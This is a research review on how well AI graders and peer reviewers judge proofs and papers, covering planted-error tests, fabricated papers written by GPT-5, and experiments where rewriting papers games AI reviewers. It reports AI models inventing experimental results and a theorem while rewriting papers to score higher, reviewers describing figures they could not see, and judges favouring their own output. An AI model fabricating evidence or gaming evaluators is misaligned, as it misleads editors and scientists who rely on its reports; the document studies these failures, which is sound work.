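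People reviewing real code changes seem less easily impressed by a good description. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 675 pull requests with 2,823 commit messages, the short notes attached to each saved change. Pull requests whose messages explained what had changed and why were not consistently accepted more often or reviewed faster. This is only a correlation, and the better messages may have accompanied harder changes. A direct test would use the four-cell design, giving the same buggy and working changes both polished and bare descriptions.

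### Grading proofs written in ordinary language

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check without a translation, so tests of LLM graders depend on human experts. The experts' yes/no verdicts are fairly reliable. Graders of AI-written proofs for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) flagged fewer than 3% as uncertain. Partway through, they began to receive summaries by OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers compared how often o4-mini and the graders agreed before and after this change, to check that the summaries weren't biasing the graders.

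Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested graders on polished proofs with planted errors. They made 48 proofs by inserting subtle mistakes, such as applying a lemma without justifying it, into reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They chose each mistake so that the proof would lose a particular number of points under the official 0-to-7 marking scheme. Two experts graded the proofs. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.76, and their scores were within a point of each other 85% of the time.

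The table shows how four models did when they had both the reference solution and the marking scheme. Each model graded every proof 16 times, and the most common grade counted.

| Grader | Agreement with experts (kappa) | Average grading error (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.2 |

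Three of the four graders were too generous by an average of 1.4 to 2.2 points, which is a lot on a seven-point scale. These averages don't show how often a grader would accept an invalid proof as complete. The graders may have missed some errors and deducted too little for others. All the proofs were well written, so it is unclear whether fluency raised the scores. Stronger models have come out since, so the best current graders may do better.

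The reference solution and marking scheme raised kappa by an average of 0.06 across the models, and no model got above 0.53 without them. A grader without them has to solve an olympiad problem before it can mark a solution. But GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed with the experts less when given this material. Ospanov and colleagues found that small models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up instead.

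The extra material can also change how strict a grader is. In a separate test with its reasoning mode turned off, Qwen3.5-27B graded 3.4 points too low on average without the material and 1.5 points too high with it. It also ranked the proofs better with the material, with kappa rising from −0.11 to 0.36. The scores may have been too high because a flawed proof adapted from the reference solution looks right beside it. If so, the same grader might be harsher on proofs that take a different route. Grading correct and incorrect proofs that don't resemble the reference would test this.

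Ospanov and colleagues also tried having the model argue for each of the eight possible grades before choosing one. The model then repeatedly rated how fair those arguments were, making more attempts on grades that looked promising or uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro's average error fell from 1.4 points to 0.3, and its kappa rose to 0.63. Qwen3.5-27B's kappa rose to 0.57, but it went from being 1.8 points too generous to 1.0 too harsh. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it is much less useful for new mathematics.

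Even competition problems may not come with a detailed marking scheme. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), LLMs wrote the schemes for 145 competition problems, and two experts rated samples to help choose the model and prompt. A mistake in a generated scheme could make a grader consistently wrong, so checking the schemes matters as much as checking the grades.

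Researchers have been cautious about relying on these graders. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced an automatic grader that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reference solution and guidelines. The paper calls the grader a reasonable proxy for experts but uses human grades for all its main results. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) compared grades from six setups of more recent models with human grades on an undergraduate discrete mathematics exam. It recommends using the models as teaching assistants whose work an instructor can check, not as independent graders.

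## Whether AI peer reviewers catch errors

Unlike a proof grader, a reviewer of a new scientific paper has no reference solution to compare it with, so researchers test reviewers by planting errors in papers. They tested human reviewers this way long before language models could review papers, and the humans missed most of the errors.

### How many errors human reviewers find

Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. Some could see the authors' names, and some had to sign their reports. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses, with no significant differences between the groups. One group didn't know it was in a study, so the average probably isn't low just because reviewers took a test less seriously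 than a real review.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran an experiment with 607 reviewers from the BMJ, a leading British medical journal. Each reviewer was due to receive three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. On average, they found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the nine. Training some of the reviewers, either face to face or with a self-study package, made little difference. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

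Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If three reviewers each had a 29% chance of finding an error and worked independently, at least one of them would find it 64% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because some errors are harder to find than others and all three reviewers would tend to miss those.

The BMJ reviewers' recommendations were at least related to the errors they found. The error they noticed most often was biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had noticed it, compared with under 40% of the others.

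### Two AI reviewers and 145 planted errors

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two language models that read both text and images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers. Some changed a number in the abstract so that it no longer matched the results, some reversed a conclusion, and some misdescribed a figure. Each paper still contained the evidence against its planted errors, so a careful reader could have caught them.

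An error counted as found only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong. The models found 12.1% of the errors in ordinary reviews and 22.2% when instructed to verify the paper's claims.

| | Qwen, text only | Qwen, with figures | Pixtral, text only | Pixtral, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 11% | 6% | 18% | 14% |
| Told to verify | 22% | 16% | 25% | 25% |

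How often the models caught an error depended heavily on its type. In ordinary reviews, Pixtral caught about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a result described as significant with a *p*-value of 0.08, when the usual cutoff is 0.05. A reviewer can spot that error from the sentence alone. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth in a paper whose tables show it rising.

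The instruction to verify told the models to check numbers in the abstract against the results, and descriptions of figures against the figures, which is where Alharbi had planted many of the errors. It might help less with errors that nobody anticipated.

The models' scores for the unaltered papers were also a poor guide to quality. Human reviewers' scores averaged 3.4 for clear rejections, 5.4 for borderline papers and 6.8 for clear acceptances. When given only the text, both models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. When they were also given the papers' figures, the averages ranged from 7.1 to 8.1. Alharbi also had Qwen act as an editor and decide whether to accept each paper after reading it and its reviews. Its decisions matched the conference's in 60.6% of cases, exactly as often as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6. That rule probably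 accepted nearly every paper, because the scores were so high.

When figures were added, the models gave papers higher scores but detected fewer errors. Qwen's scores rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points and Pixtral's by 0.1 to 0.2. Some increase may be reasonable, since a paper with its figures is more complete. The fall in detection is harder to justify, because the models had all the same text as before. The cause may be that they had more material to get through. In half of the text-only reviews, the models described figures they couldn't see, although their instructions were to write "not assessable".

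These detection rates are lower than the BMJ reviewers', but the comparison is rough. The BMJ papers had flaws in the design of medical research, while Alharbi's were machine-learning papers altered to contain internal contradictions, and no people reviewed the altered versions. Both models are fairly old, with downloadable weights, and are well behind the best current models. Besides reviewing the papers, Pixtral proposed the errors and judged which ones the reviews had found. Alharbi rechecked 63 of these judgments and found that 92% were right.

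Alharbi never varied the fluency of the papers, so the experiment can't show whether good prose helped to hide the errors.

### Stronger models and harder errors

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models on altered versions of papers accepted at another large machine-learning conference in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 picked out a paper's main claims and edited the text to introduce an error that would invalidate one of them. Five leading models of the time then read each altered paper and listed up to ten passages that might contain errors, most serious first. The table shows how often the planted error was among them.

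| Model | First passage | First three | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5 leads partly because it listed more passages, usually nine to Gemini's four. About one in 22 of the passages GPT-5 listed contained a planted error, though some of the others may have had real problems that the authors and the conference's reviewers had missed.

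Xi and colleagues deliberately made the test difficult. They first discarded errors that looked too easy. Then the model that had inserted each error tried to find it in a fresh conversation, told only that someone had broken one of the paper's claims. GPT-5 found 53% of its own errors and Gemini found 47%, and they discarded those too. The final 713 papers therefore contain only errors that a strong model had missed. GPT-5 would presumably have scored well above 39% on the errors as originally written, and the 39% can't be compared with Alharbi's 12%.

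The results may also be out of date, because all five models in the table now have much stronger successors. Xi and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 3.7, which often found no errors, and replaced it with a version released later the same year.

### Asking for errors or asking for a review

Xi and colleagues asked the models only to find errors, partly because of a 2023 experiment in which Liu and Shah gave GPT-4 thirteen papers with deliberate errors. GPT-4 had difficulty finding the errors when asked to review the papers, and did better when asked specifically to look for them.

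One likely reason is that reviewers also have to summarise the paper, comment on its novelty and importance, and list its strengths and weaknesses. Many common criticisms, such as a request for more experiments, could be made of almost any paper, so a model can write a plausible review without checking any numbers. People may have a similar problem. Xi and colleagues cite research showing that people who evaluate several criteria at once can do a worse job on each.

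Asking a model to find errors may also just make it more likely to object, as asking for a fix may have done with Jin and Chen's code reviewers. Counting false alarms on unaltered papers would show whether this happened.

Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, had a range of automatic reviewers review papers with and without planted flaws in their logic. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews. As Xi and colleagues point out, Dycke and Gurevych asked for reviews and measured how much attention they gave to the soundness of the work, rather than whether they located the flaw. This measure might not change if a reviewer replaced a generic complaint about soundness with an accurate one. Still, a reviewer that noticed broken logic would probably write more about it.

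### Papers about experiments that never happened

The tests described so far used genuine papers with planted errors. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write entire machine-learning papers without running any experiments, inventing the data, figures and tables. Each paper used one of five ways of looking convincing, or all five. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed the papers.

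The panel accepted a paper if its average rating was at least 7. Jiang and colleagues chose this cutoff because, on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, it gave an acceptance rate closest to the conference's 32%. They also tried a looser cutoff of 6.67, at which they estimated that people would accept a real paper at least half the time. The last column of the table shows how often at least one reviewer raised a concern about the paper's integrity.

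| What the fabricated paper emphasised | Accepted, cutoff 7 | Accepted, cutoff 6.67 | Integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated gains | 67% | 82% | 40% |
| Elaborate statistics | 54% | 70% | 32% |
| All five together | 52% | 69% | 52% |
| Polished presentation | 44% | 59% | 31% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35% | 54% | 34% |
| Comparisons chosen to flatter | 32% | 49% | 35% |

Polish here means consistent terms, correct cross-references, matching captions and professional typography. It was less effective than exaggerated results or elaborate statistics, both of which change what the paper claims. So the reviewers seem to have responded more to impressive evidence than to tidy presentation, and such evidence would be a good reason to accept a paper if it were real.

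The experiment can't show how much the polish added, because every fabricated paper used at least one of the five strategies. And GPT-5 wrote them all, so even the ones that didn't emphasise polish were presumably fluent.

It is also unclear how many of these papers a good reviewer could have caught. The models saw only the text and couldn't rerun an experiment or ask for the data. If someone invents a consistent set of results, a reader may have no way of knowing they are fake. No humans reviewed these papers, so there is no human acceptance rate to compare with the models'.

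The headline figure differs between versions of the paper. The preprint, which first appeared in October 2025, gives acceptance rates of up to 82%, in line with the table. Every rate in its comparison of strategies is 32% or higher. The abstract that Jiang and colleagues published with the conference version in July 2026 gives "up to 18%", and a copy of the abstract on the NeurIPS website omits the number. The difference is unexplained. It may be a slip, since 18 is 100 minus 82, or the experiment may have changed.

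### Reviewers who object and accept anyway

Some reviews raised doubts about a paper's integrity but still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. Among the papers that emphasised statistics, o3 did this for 52% of those it had concerns about, compared with 30% among the polished papers. In three of the six groups, o4-mini gave an accepting score to every paper it had concerns about, but these were only a handful of cases because it had raised concerns about fewer than 6% of the papers in those groups.

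A reviewer can reasonably accept a paper despite a small doubt, and o3's concerns may have lowered its scores without lowering them enough for rejection. Comparing these rates with o3's acceptance rate for papers it had no concerns about would help test this. Still, doubts about whether the results are real should count for a lot. Wu and Aji similarly found that GPT-4 noticed factual errors in chatbot answers but gave them too little weight. An editor who looks only at the scores would miss o3's concerns.

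Jiang and colleagues then added a fraud check to the review. The models had to label each paper's claims as supported or possibly fabricated, and quote evidence. In a mix of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share that at least one reviewer flagged for an integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%.

They also asked the models only about fabrication, without requesting a review. The table shows the results for o3, the only one of the three models that did clearly better than guessing when it combined the check with a review. *d*′ measures how well a judge tells good work from bad.

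| Task given to o3 | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review plus fraud check | 82% | 45% | 1.0 |
| Fraud check only | 98% | 84% | 1.1 |

In the second task, o3 cast doubt on more papers of both kinds, real and fabricated, and its ability to tell them apart hardly changed. If we looked only at the fabricated papers, the second task would seem far better than the first. A tool that casts doubt on 84% of real papers would be useless to an editor and unfair to the authors.

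### More favourable evidence

Newer models are better at telling strong submissions from weak ones, which is one part of a reviewer's job. Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, tested AIPR, a commercial reviewing tool that Georgantas develops, on ICLR 2026 submissions. Using GPT-5.4, the tool scored a randomly chosen accepted paper higher than a randomly chosen rejected one 87% of the time. With only a one-paragraph prompt asking how good the paper was, GPT-5.4 did so 80% of the time. The conference announced its decisions after the model's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorised them.

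AIPR's result looks like progress, since Alharbi's older models gave rejected and accepted papers from the same conference almost the same average scores. But predicting a decision doesn't require finding errors, and the human reviewers behind those decisions probably missed many. Novelty and applicability make up 70% of the weight in AIPR's overall score, while rigour makes up 17% and clarity 9%.

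Not all AI reviewers inflate scores. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 conference papers. Most models were more generous than people, and Llama 3.3 70B was too generous by 1.5 to 2.4 points. But GPT-5.4 rated papers from two earlier years of ICLR about half a point lower than people did. It may have seen some of those papers and their reviews in training.

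Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than people did. For GPT-5.4 the difference was 15 percentage points. This might mean that AI reviewers give less weight to presentation, or only that they can follow difficult prose more easily than people can. The share of comments about clarity doesn't show how much clarity affects the score.

The most encouraging result comes from AAAI, one of the largest AI conferences, which added AI-written reviews to the human ones for its 2026 meeting. Participants in this pilot preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors (Biswas et al., 2026). This result deserves some weight because the submissions were real and the participants knew the field. It suggests that AI reviews can raise technical points that people find useful, even if the models miss most of the errors in a deliberately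 difficult test.

We can't tell from this preference how many errors the AI reviews missed, since participants could only give credit for the ones they saw. The preference may also partly reflect how the reviews were written. Xi and colleagues cite experiments in which people evaluating peer reviews paid too much attention to style relative to substance. Li, Xiong and colleagues found that the models' reviews were mostly two to three times as long as human ones, which could make them look more thorough than they are.

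## Whether rewriting alone raises AI review scores

Several 2026 studies compared AI reviewers' scores for real papers before and after language models rewrote them, unlike Jiang and colleagues' experiment, which used fabricated papers. Only the presentation changed, so these studies can't show whether good presentation hides errors.

### How far the scores moved

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave two language models 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions, each with an AI review, and asked for one full rewrite of each that would score higher. They tried four prompts and had three models review the rewrites. Across all 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10.

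In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of each paper's text. Their main sample was 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI. A model wrote three kinds of new abstract: one kept the original meaning, one started afresh from a summary of the paper, and one exaggerated the paper's contribution. For each kind, it wrote at least 20 versions, and the researchers kept the one that the AI reviewer scored highest. They then compared eight reviews of the original paper with eight of the new version.

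For about 38% of the papers, at least one kind of abstract raised the score significantly. Those papers gained an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a system that could rewrite a paper's prose but could not change its results, figures, equations or proofs. The system revised each of more than 500 recent preprints up to eight times in response to AI reviews and kept the best version. Scores rose by 1.47 points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, 1.24 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 with GPT-5-mini, an average of 1.21.

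| Study | What could change | Papers | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | The whole text, in one rewrite | 60 | 0.45 |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | The abstract only | 80 | 1.31 and 0.88, successes only |
| Yang and colleagues | Prose, but not results, figures, equations or proofs | Over 500 | 1.21 |

The gains from new abstracts cover only papers whose scores rose significantly, so they can't be compared directly with Baumann and colleagues' smaller gain of 0.45. If the other papers' scores stayed the same on average, the gain over all 80 papers would be about 0.5 points with Gemini and 0.3 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

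### Choosing the best version

Picking the best of several versions can produce apparent gains by luck. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of abstract per paper, each at the 5% significance level. Even if rewriting had no effect, up to 15% of papers could count as successes. The observed 38% is well above that, so the effect is probably real, but 15% is a fairer baseline than zero.

They also report that, for more than 60% of papers, at least one of the three rewritten abstracts raised the average score, significantly or not. This shows very little, because if the original and the three rewrites were equally good, one of the rewrites would have the highest average score 75% of the time, ignoring ties.

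The results for 20 papers from the journal *Nature Communications* are weaker. One kind of rewrite succeeded on four of the papers with Gemini and on one with GPT-5.4 Mini. Chance alone would produce one success in 20. These papers are about twice as long, so the abstract is a smaller part of what the reviewer reads.

Luck can't explain much of Yang and colleagues' result. When the same model reviewed the same paper repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.28 points, and each version's score was the average of three reviews. If all eight versions were equally good, the highest of the eight scores would typically be only 0.1 to 0.2 points too high.

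Some of the gain depended on which model reviewed the papers. On a subset of the papers, scores rose by 1.42 points when the reviewer was the model that had guided the revisions, and by 0.88 when it was a different one. The smallest rise was 0.13, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed papers revised with GPT-5-mini's feedback.

Repeated revision seems to be the main reason Yang and colleagues found a larger effect than Baumann and colleagues. When Yang and colleagues tried a single full rewrite on a subset of their papers, scores rose by 0.33 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their full system raised scores on the same papers by 1.53 and 1.02 points.

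### Framing matters more than polish

Li, Zhang and colleagues found that successful rewrites of the abstract raised the scores for soundness and contribution more than the score for presentation, though the experiments were the same. Presentation scores may have had less room to rise. But soundness is supposed to measure whether the methods are valid and the evidence supports the claims. Although a better abstract can make a paper clearer, it can't make the methods more valid.

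The new abstracts also don't seem to have been much more fluent. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured fluency by how well an older language model, GPT-2 XL, could predict the text. Two kinds of abstract showed no obvious change, and they report that the kind written from a summary became slightly less fluent. The direction of that small change is uncertain, because the formula printed in the paper gives higher fluency scores to less predictable text, the reverse of their description. Predictability is also only a rough measure of fluency.

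Yang and colleagues compared how often different kinds of revision by their system became the new best version. The rate was 49.3% for revisions that changed the paper's positioning against earlier work and 44.9% for those that expanded the discussion of existing results. For revisions that polished the prose, it was 27.8%, slightly below the overall rate of 30.8%.

This comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because each revision could combine several kinds of edit and the system chose the edits in response to the reviews. The system might have tried polishing mainly when a paper had no easier improvements left.

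Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, ran a cleaner test. They took 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, spread evenly from very low to very high human scores, and had two models change one aspect of the writing at a time. The models strengthened each aspect in one version and weakened it in another. The table shows the average change in score from the original, across five AI reviewers and two review prompts.

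| Aspect of the writing | Pushed up | Pushed down |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favorable results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Boldness of novelty claims | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

More sophisticated language barely changed scores, while the emphasis on favorable results changed them by about 0.6 points between the two versions. The rewriting models had instructions to keep the reported values and comparisons, so a reviewer could have judged the results from the tables in either version. The reviewers seem to have relied partly on the paper's description of its results. This fits Alharbi's finding that AI reviewers missed statements that reversed a trend in the paper's tables.

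As in the study of abstracts, the changes in emphasis and novelty claims affected soundness and contribution scores more than presentation scores.

Confident wording is another aspect of framing. *Style over Substance? Linguistic Bias in LLM-based Peer Review*, by Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), compared confident and cautious versions of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, and versions with features typical of native and non-native writers. Confidence had a strong, consistent effect on six AI reviewers. Native or non-native style had a much smaller effect, which varied by model.

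The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging words per 1,000, compared with 1.5 in the originals. The confident versions were much closer to the originals, so some of the score difference may be a penalty for excessive hedging. That would fit Li, Wang and colleagues' results, in which timid novelty claims lowered scores more than bold ones raised them. Hedging doesn't always lower scores, though. Baumann and colleagues' rewrites added more hedging words than they removed, and the papers' scores still rose.

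Fluency in the narrow sense is therefore not the main reason that rewriting raises AI review scores. But these experiments tested only competent prose. The non-native versions had to be grammatical and publishable, and prose with simple vocabulary can be fluent. A paper full of grammatical errors might still lose points, as the ungrammatical answers did in Wu and Aji's experiment.

### Do the rewritten papers deserve higher scores?

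One could object that clearer papers should score higher, because review forms include questions about presentation and a reviewer who understands a method better may have good reason to think more highly of it.

Baumann and colleagues agree that language models can improve readability and grammar, but reply that their rewrites added no experiments and aimed at the AI reviewer's preferences rather than at better science. This is only a partial answer, because aiming at a reviewer's preferences would improve a paper if the preferences were good. They also point out that the rewritten papers became more alike, but that is a separate concern from whether each paper deserved its score.

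Yang and colleagues argue that the reviews changed more than clearer writing could justify. One reviewer criticized a paper for using only two datasets. After the rewrite called the same two datasets "complementary data regimes", the reviewer repeated that phrase as a strength and softened the criticism, and the paper's score rose from 3 to 6.

Other changes to the same review are easier to defend, because a careful human reviewer might well have made them too. The original review criticized the lack of a computational complexity analysis. The rewrite added one to the discussion, and the criticism disappeared. The original review also called for a comparison with similar measures. The rewrite explained why one comparison was impractical, and the new review acknowledged the explanation but still noted that the comparison was missing.

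This example also shows how hard it is to rewrite a paper without changing its content. Yang and colleagues had three people compare 30 original papers with their rewrites, without knowing which was which. By a preset standard, 20 of the 30 pairs had the same scientific content. The experimental setup was almost always unchanged, scoring 1.93 out of 2 on average. The main claims averaged only 0.97, where a score of 1 meant partly different or unclear.

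The 1.21-point gain that Yang and colleagues report isn't purely an effect of presentation. They see the rewriting as a change in framing that left the science intact, but it changed the claims, and a paper's claims are part of its content. If the new claims went beyond the evidence, a careful reviewer should still have lowered the score.

The problem is worse in Baumann and colleagues' study, because their prompts asked the model to add missing content. They inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained invented experimental results and another a theorem that the original didn't prove. Some of the 0.45-point gain may therefore come from fabricated evidence.

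Having human experts rate the original and rewritten versions blind would help show how much of the gain is deserved. If rewriting raised AI scores by 1.2 points but experts' scores by only 0.3, the other 0.9 points would be hard to defend as a reward for clarity. If both rose by 1.2, AI reviewers would be no easier to sway than people, but the gain still might not be deserved, since framing can sway people too. Experts could help check this by rating soundness separately from clarity.

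None of the three main studies collected human ratings of the rewritten papers' quality, and Li, Wang and colleagues have human scores only for the original papers. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that experts would consider the original and rewritten papers about equally good. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, people judged whether the content was the same, not how good it was. Baumann and colleagues include AI reviews of their own paper in an appendix, and the one by GPT-5.1 lists the lack of blind human ratings as a weakness.

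### Where the gains stop

Rewriting can't fully make up for weak experiments. Yang and colleagues found that when a paper's problems lay in its experiments, such as testing on a single dataset, its score rose at first and then levelled off around 5.0 to 5.5. On the scale they used, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it.

The AI reviewers also noticed weaknesses more than their scores suggest. Their criticisms became harsher in 31.6% of revisions and in 15.8% of the revisions that raised the score, so added praise sometimes outweighed harsher criticism.

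A general rewrite doesn't always raise scores. When Li, Wang and colleagues asked models to improve all six aspects at once, Claude Opus 4.8's rewrites raised scores by an average of 0.38 points, but GPT-5.5's raised them by only 0.03. One reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, gave GPT-5.5's rewrites lower scores than the originals. Giving GPT-5.5 an AI review to work from didn't help either. Baumann and colleagues may have got better results from OpenAI's models partly because they let the models add content.

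Stronger reviewers may also be less sensitive to framing. With Opus 4.8 as the rewriter and an ordinary review prompt, changing the emphasis on favorable results moved GPT-5 mini's scores up by 0.67 points or down by 0.37. Scores from the larger and newer GPT-5.5 moved by only 0.22 and 0.12. This compares only two models, both from the same company and both now behind the best available.

The starting score also matters. Li, Wang and colleagues found that papers with low AI scores tended to rise after a rewrite in either direction, while papers with high scores tended to fall. This may be partly regression to the mean. An unusually low score is often partly bad luck, so a second review tends to give a higher one even if nobody has changed the paper.

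Studies that start with low-scoring papers can therefore exaggerate the benefit of rewriting. For example, Li, Zhang and colleagues report a success rate above 50% for papers that the AI initially scored below 4, but below 30% for borderline papers. They averaged eight reviews to get each starting score, which should have removed most of the luck, so regression to the mean probably explains only part of that difference. It shouldn't affect Baumann and colleagues' average, because they chose papers at random.

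### AI scores as predictors of acceptance

Baumann and colleagues also tested how well AI scores predict a conference's decisions. Detection software had labelled about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as entirely AI-generated. For 8,015 papers with at least one AI review and one human review, they calculated how often an accepted paper had a higher average score than a rejected one. This happened 82% of the time with human scores and 71% of the time with AI scores.

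The comparison somewhat favors the human scores. Most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more reviews reduces noise. Among papers with at least two of each, the gap shrank from 11 points to about 5 (80% for human scores and 75% for AI scores). Decision-makers also saw all these scores and may have given more weight to reviews that looked human.

In a separate test on the 60 papers from the rewriting experiment, the AI reviewers gave much higher scores than people did. GPT-5.1 gave the original versions an average of 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them 6.1, while the human average was 4.3. The two models' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores, which is about the same as the correlation of 0.14 between two human reviewers of the same paper.

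The AI reviews that people submitted to ICLR may also understate what AI reviewers can do. Georgantas's reviewing tool, whose scores played no part in the decisions, was considerably better than those reviews at telling accepted ICLR 2026 papers from rejected ones.

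## How training produces the confusion

A judge that overrates fluent work could have learned to do so at several stages of training. Most judges start as language models pretrained to predict text. Developers then train them on human preferences, often add labels made by other models, and increasingly reward answers that a program can check. The evidence is strongest for human preferences, because researchers have measured the effects of changing both how answers are presented and how the training data is labeled. The evidence about pretraining is mostly correlational. Judges could plausibly inherit the habit from other models, but this is still largely conjecture. Some apparent cases may have little to do with fluency and occur because the judge doesn't know enough to see the error.

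### Pretraining and predictable text

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text from the tokens before it. Perplexity measures how well it does this. If the model gives the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)/*N*).

If every token has a probability of 1/5, the perplexity is 5. A lower figure means that the model finds the text more predictable.

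Because perplexity averages over all tokens, clumsy writing usually raises it more than one false fact does. Suppose a 100-token answer has a perplexity of 5. Replacing a correct number that has a probability of 1/5 with a wrong one that has a probability of 1/500 would raise perplexity only to 5.2. Ten grammatical slips with a probability of 1/100 each would raise it to 6.7. A judge that scored answers by perplexity would therefore rank the fluent wrong answer above the clumsy correct one.

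Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested how well perplexity works as a score. For criteria about the quality of the text, such as fluency and readability, low perplexity correlated with human ratings at 0.51, compared with 0.44 for scores from prompted models. On reasoning problems, the correlation was 0.16 for perplexity and 0.39 for a prompt with a full rubric. So perplexity tracks good writing much better than good reasoning, but this doesn't show that a prompted judge relies on perplexity.

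In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tried to explain self-preference, the tendency of a model to overrate its own output. They looked for signs that judges favor predictable text. They took 33,000 pairs of chatbot answers with human verdicts and grouped them by the difference in perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a model. People chose the more predictable answer more often than not, but four of the six older open models and several Llama models favored it more strongly. The pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. A model's own text has low perplexity for that model, so Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference is mainly a preference for familiar text.

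GPT-4 had the largest self-preference of the eight models they tested, though they couldn't calculate its perplexity. It agreed with people 94% of the time when people preferred its own answer, and 42% of the time when they preferred the other one. Some of that gap may be reasonable. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so an unsure judge would often be right to choose the answer that resembled GPT-4's. The disagreements also weren't always about correctness. When one user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 preferred its own list, which began with a disclaimer that it couldn't see physical objects, while people preferred one that just listed the items.

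Perplexity explains only part of these preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in the same and different languages and found a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between differences in perplexity and a judge's preferences, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge also favored English answers over Chinese ones when the difference in perplexity was the same.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether outputs met requirements that a program could check. They then compared only the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to each judge. On coding problems, nine open models were still 48% more likely to wrongly pass a failure of their own than one by an unrelated model. The figure was 3% on medical answers, and no self-preference remained on simple instructions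 such as avoiding commas. Predictability can vary widely within a quarter, so the judges' own outputs may still have been more predictable than the others.

Experiments that change the wording give better evidence of cause and effect. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that replacing words with synonyms reduced self-preference, so wording affects the verdicts. But when the judge paraphrased the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style, self-preference increased. It should have fallen if familiar wording were the whole explanation. The paper suggests that once the styles match, the judge favors the answer it agrees with.

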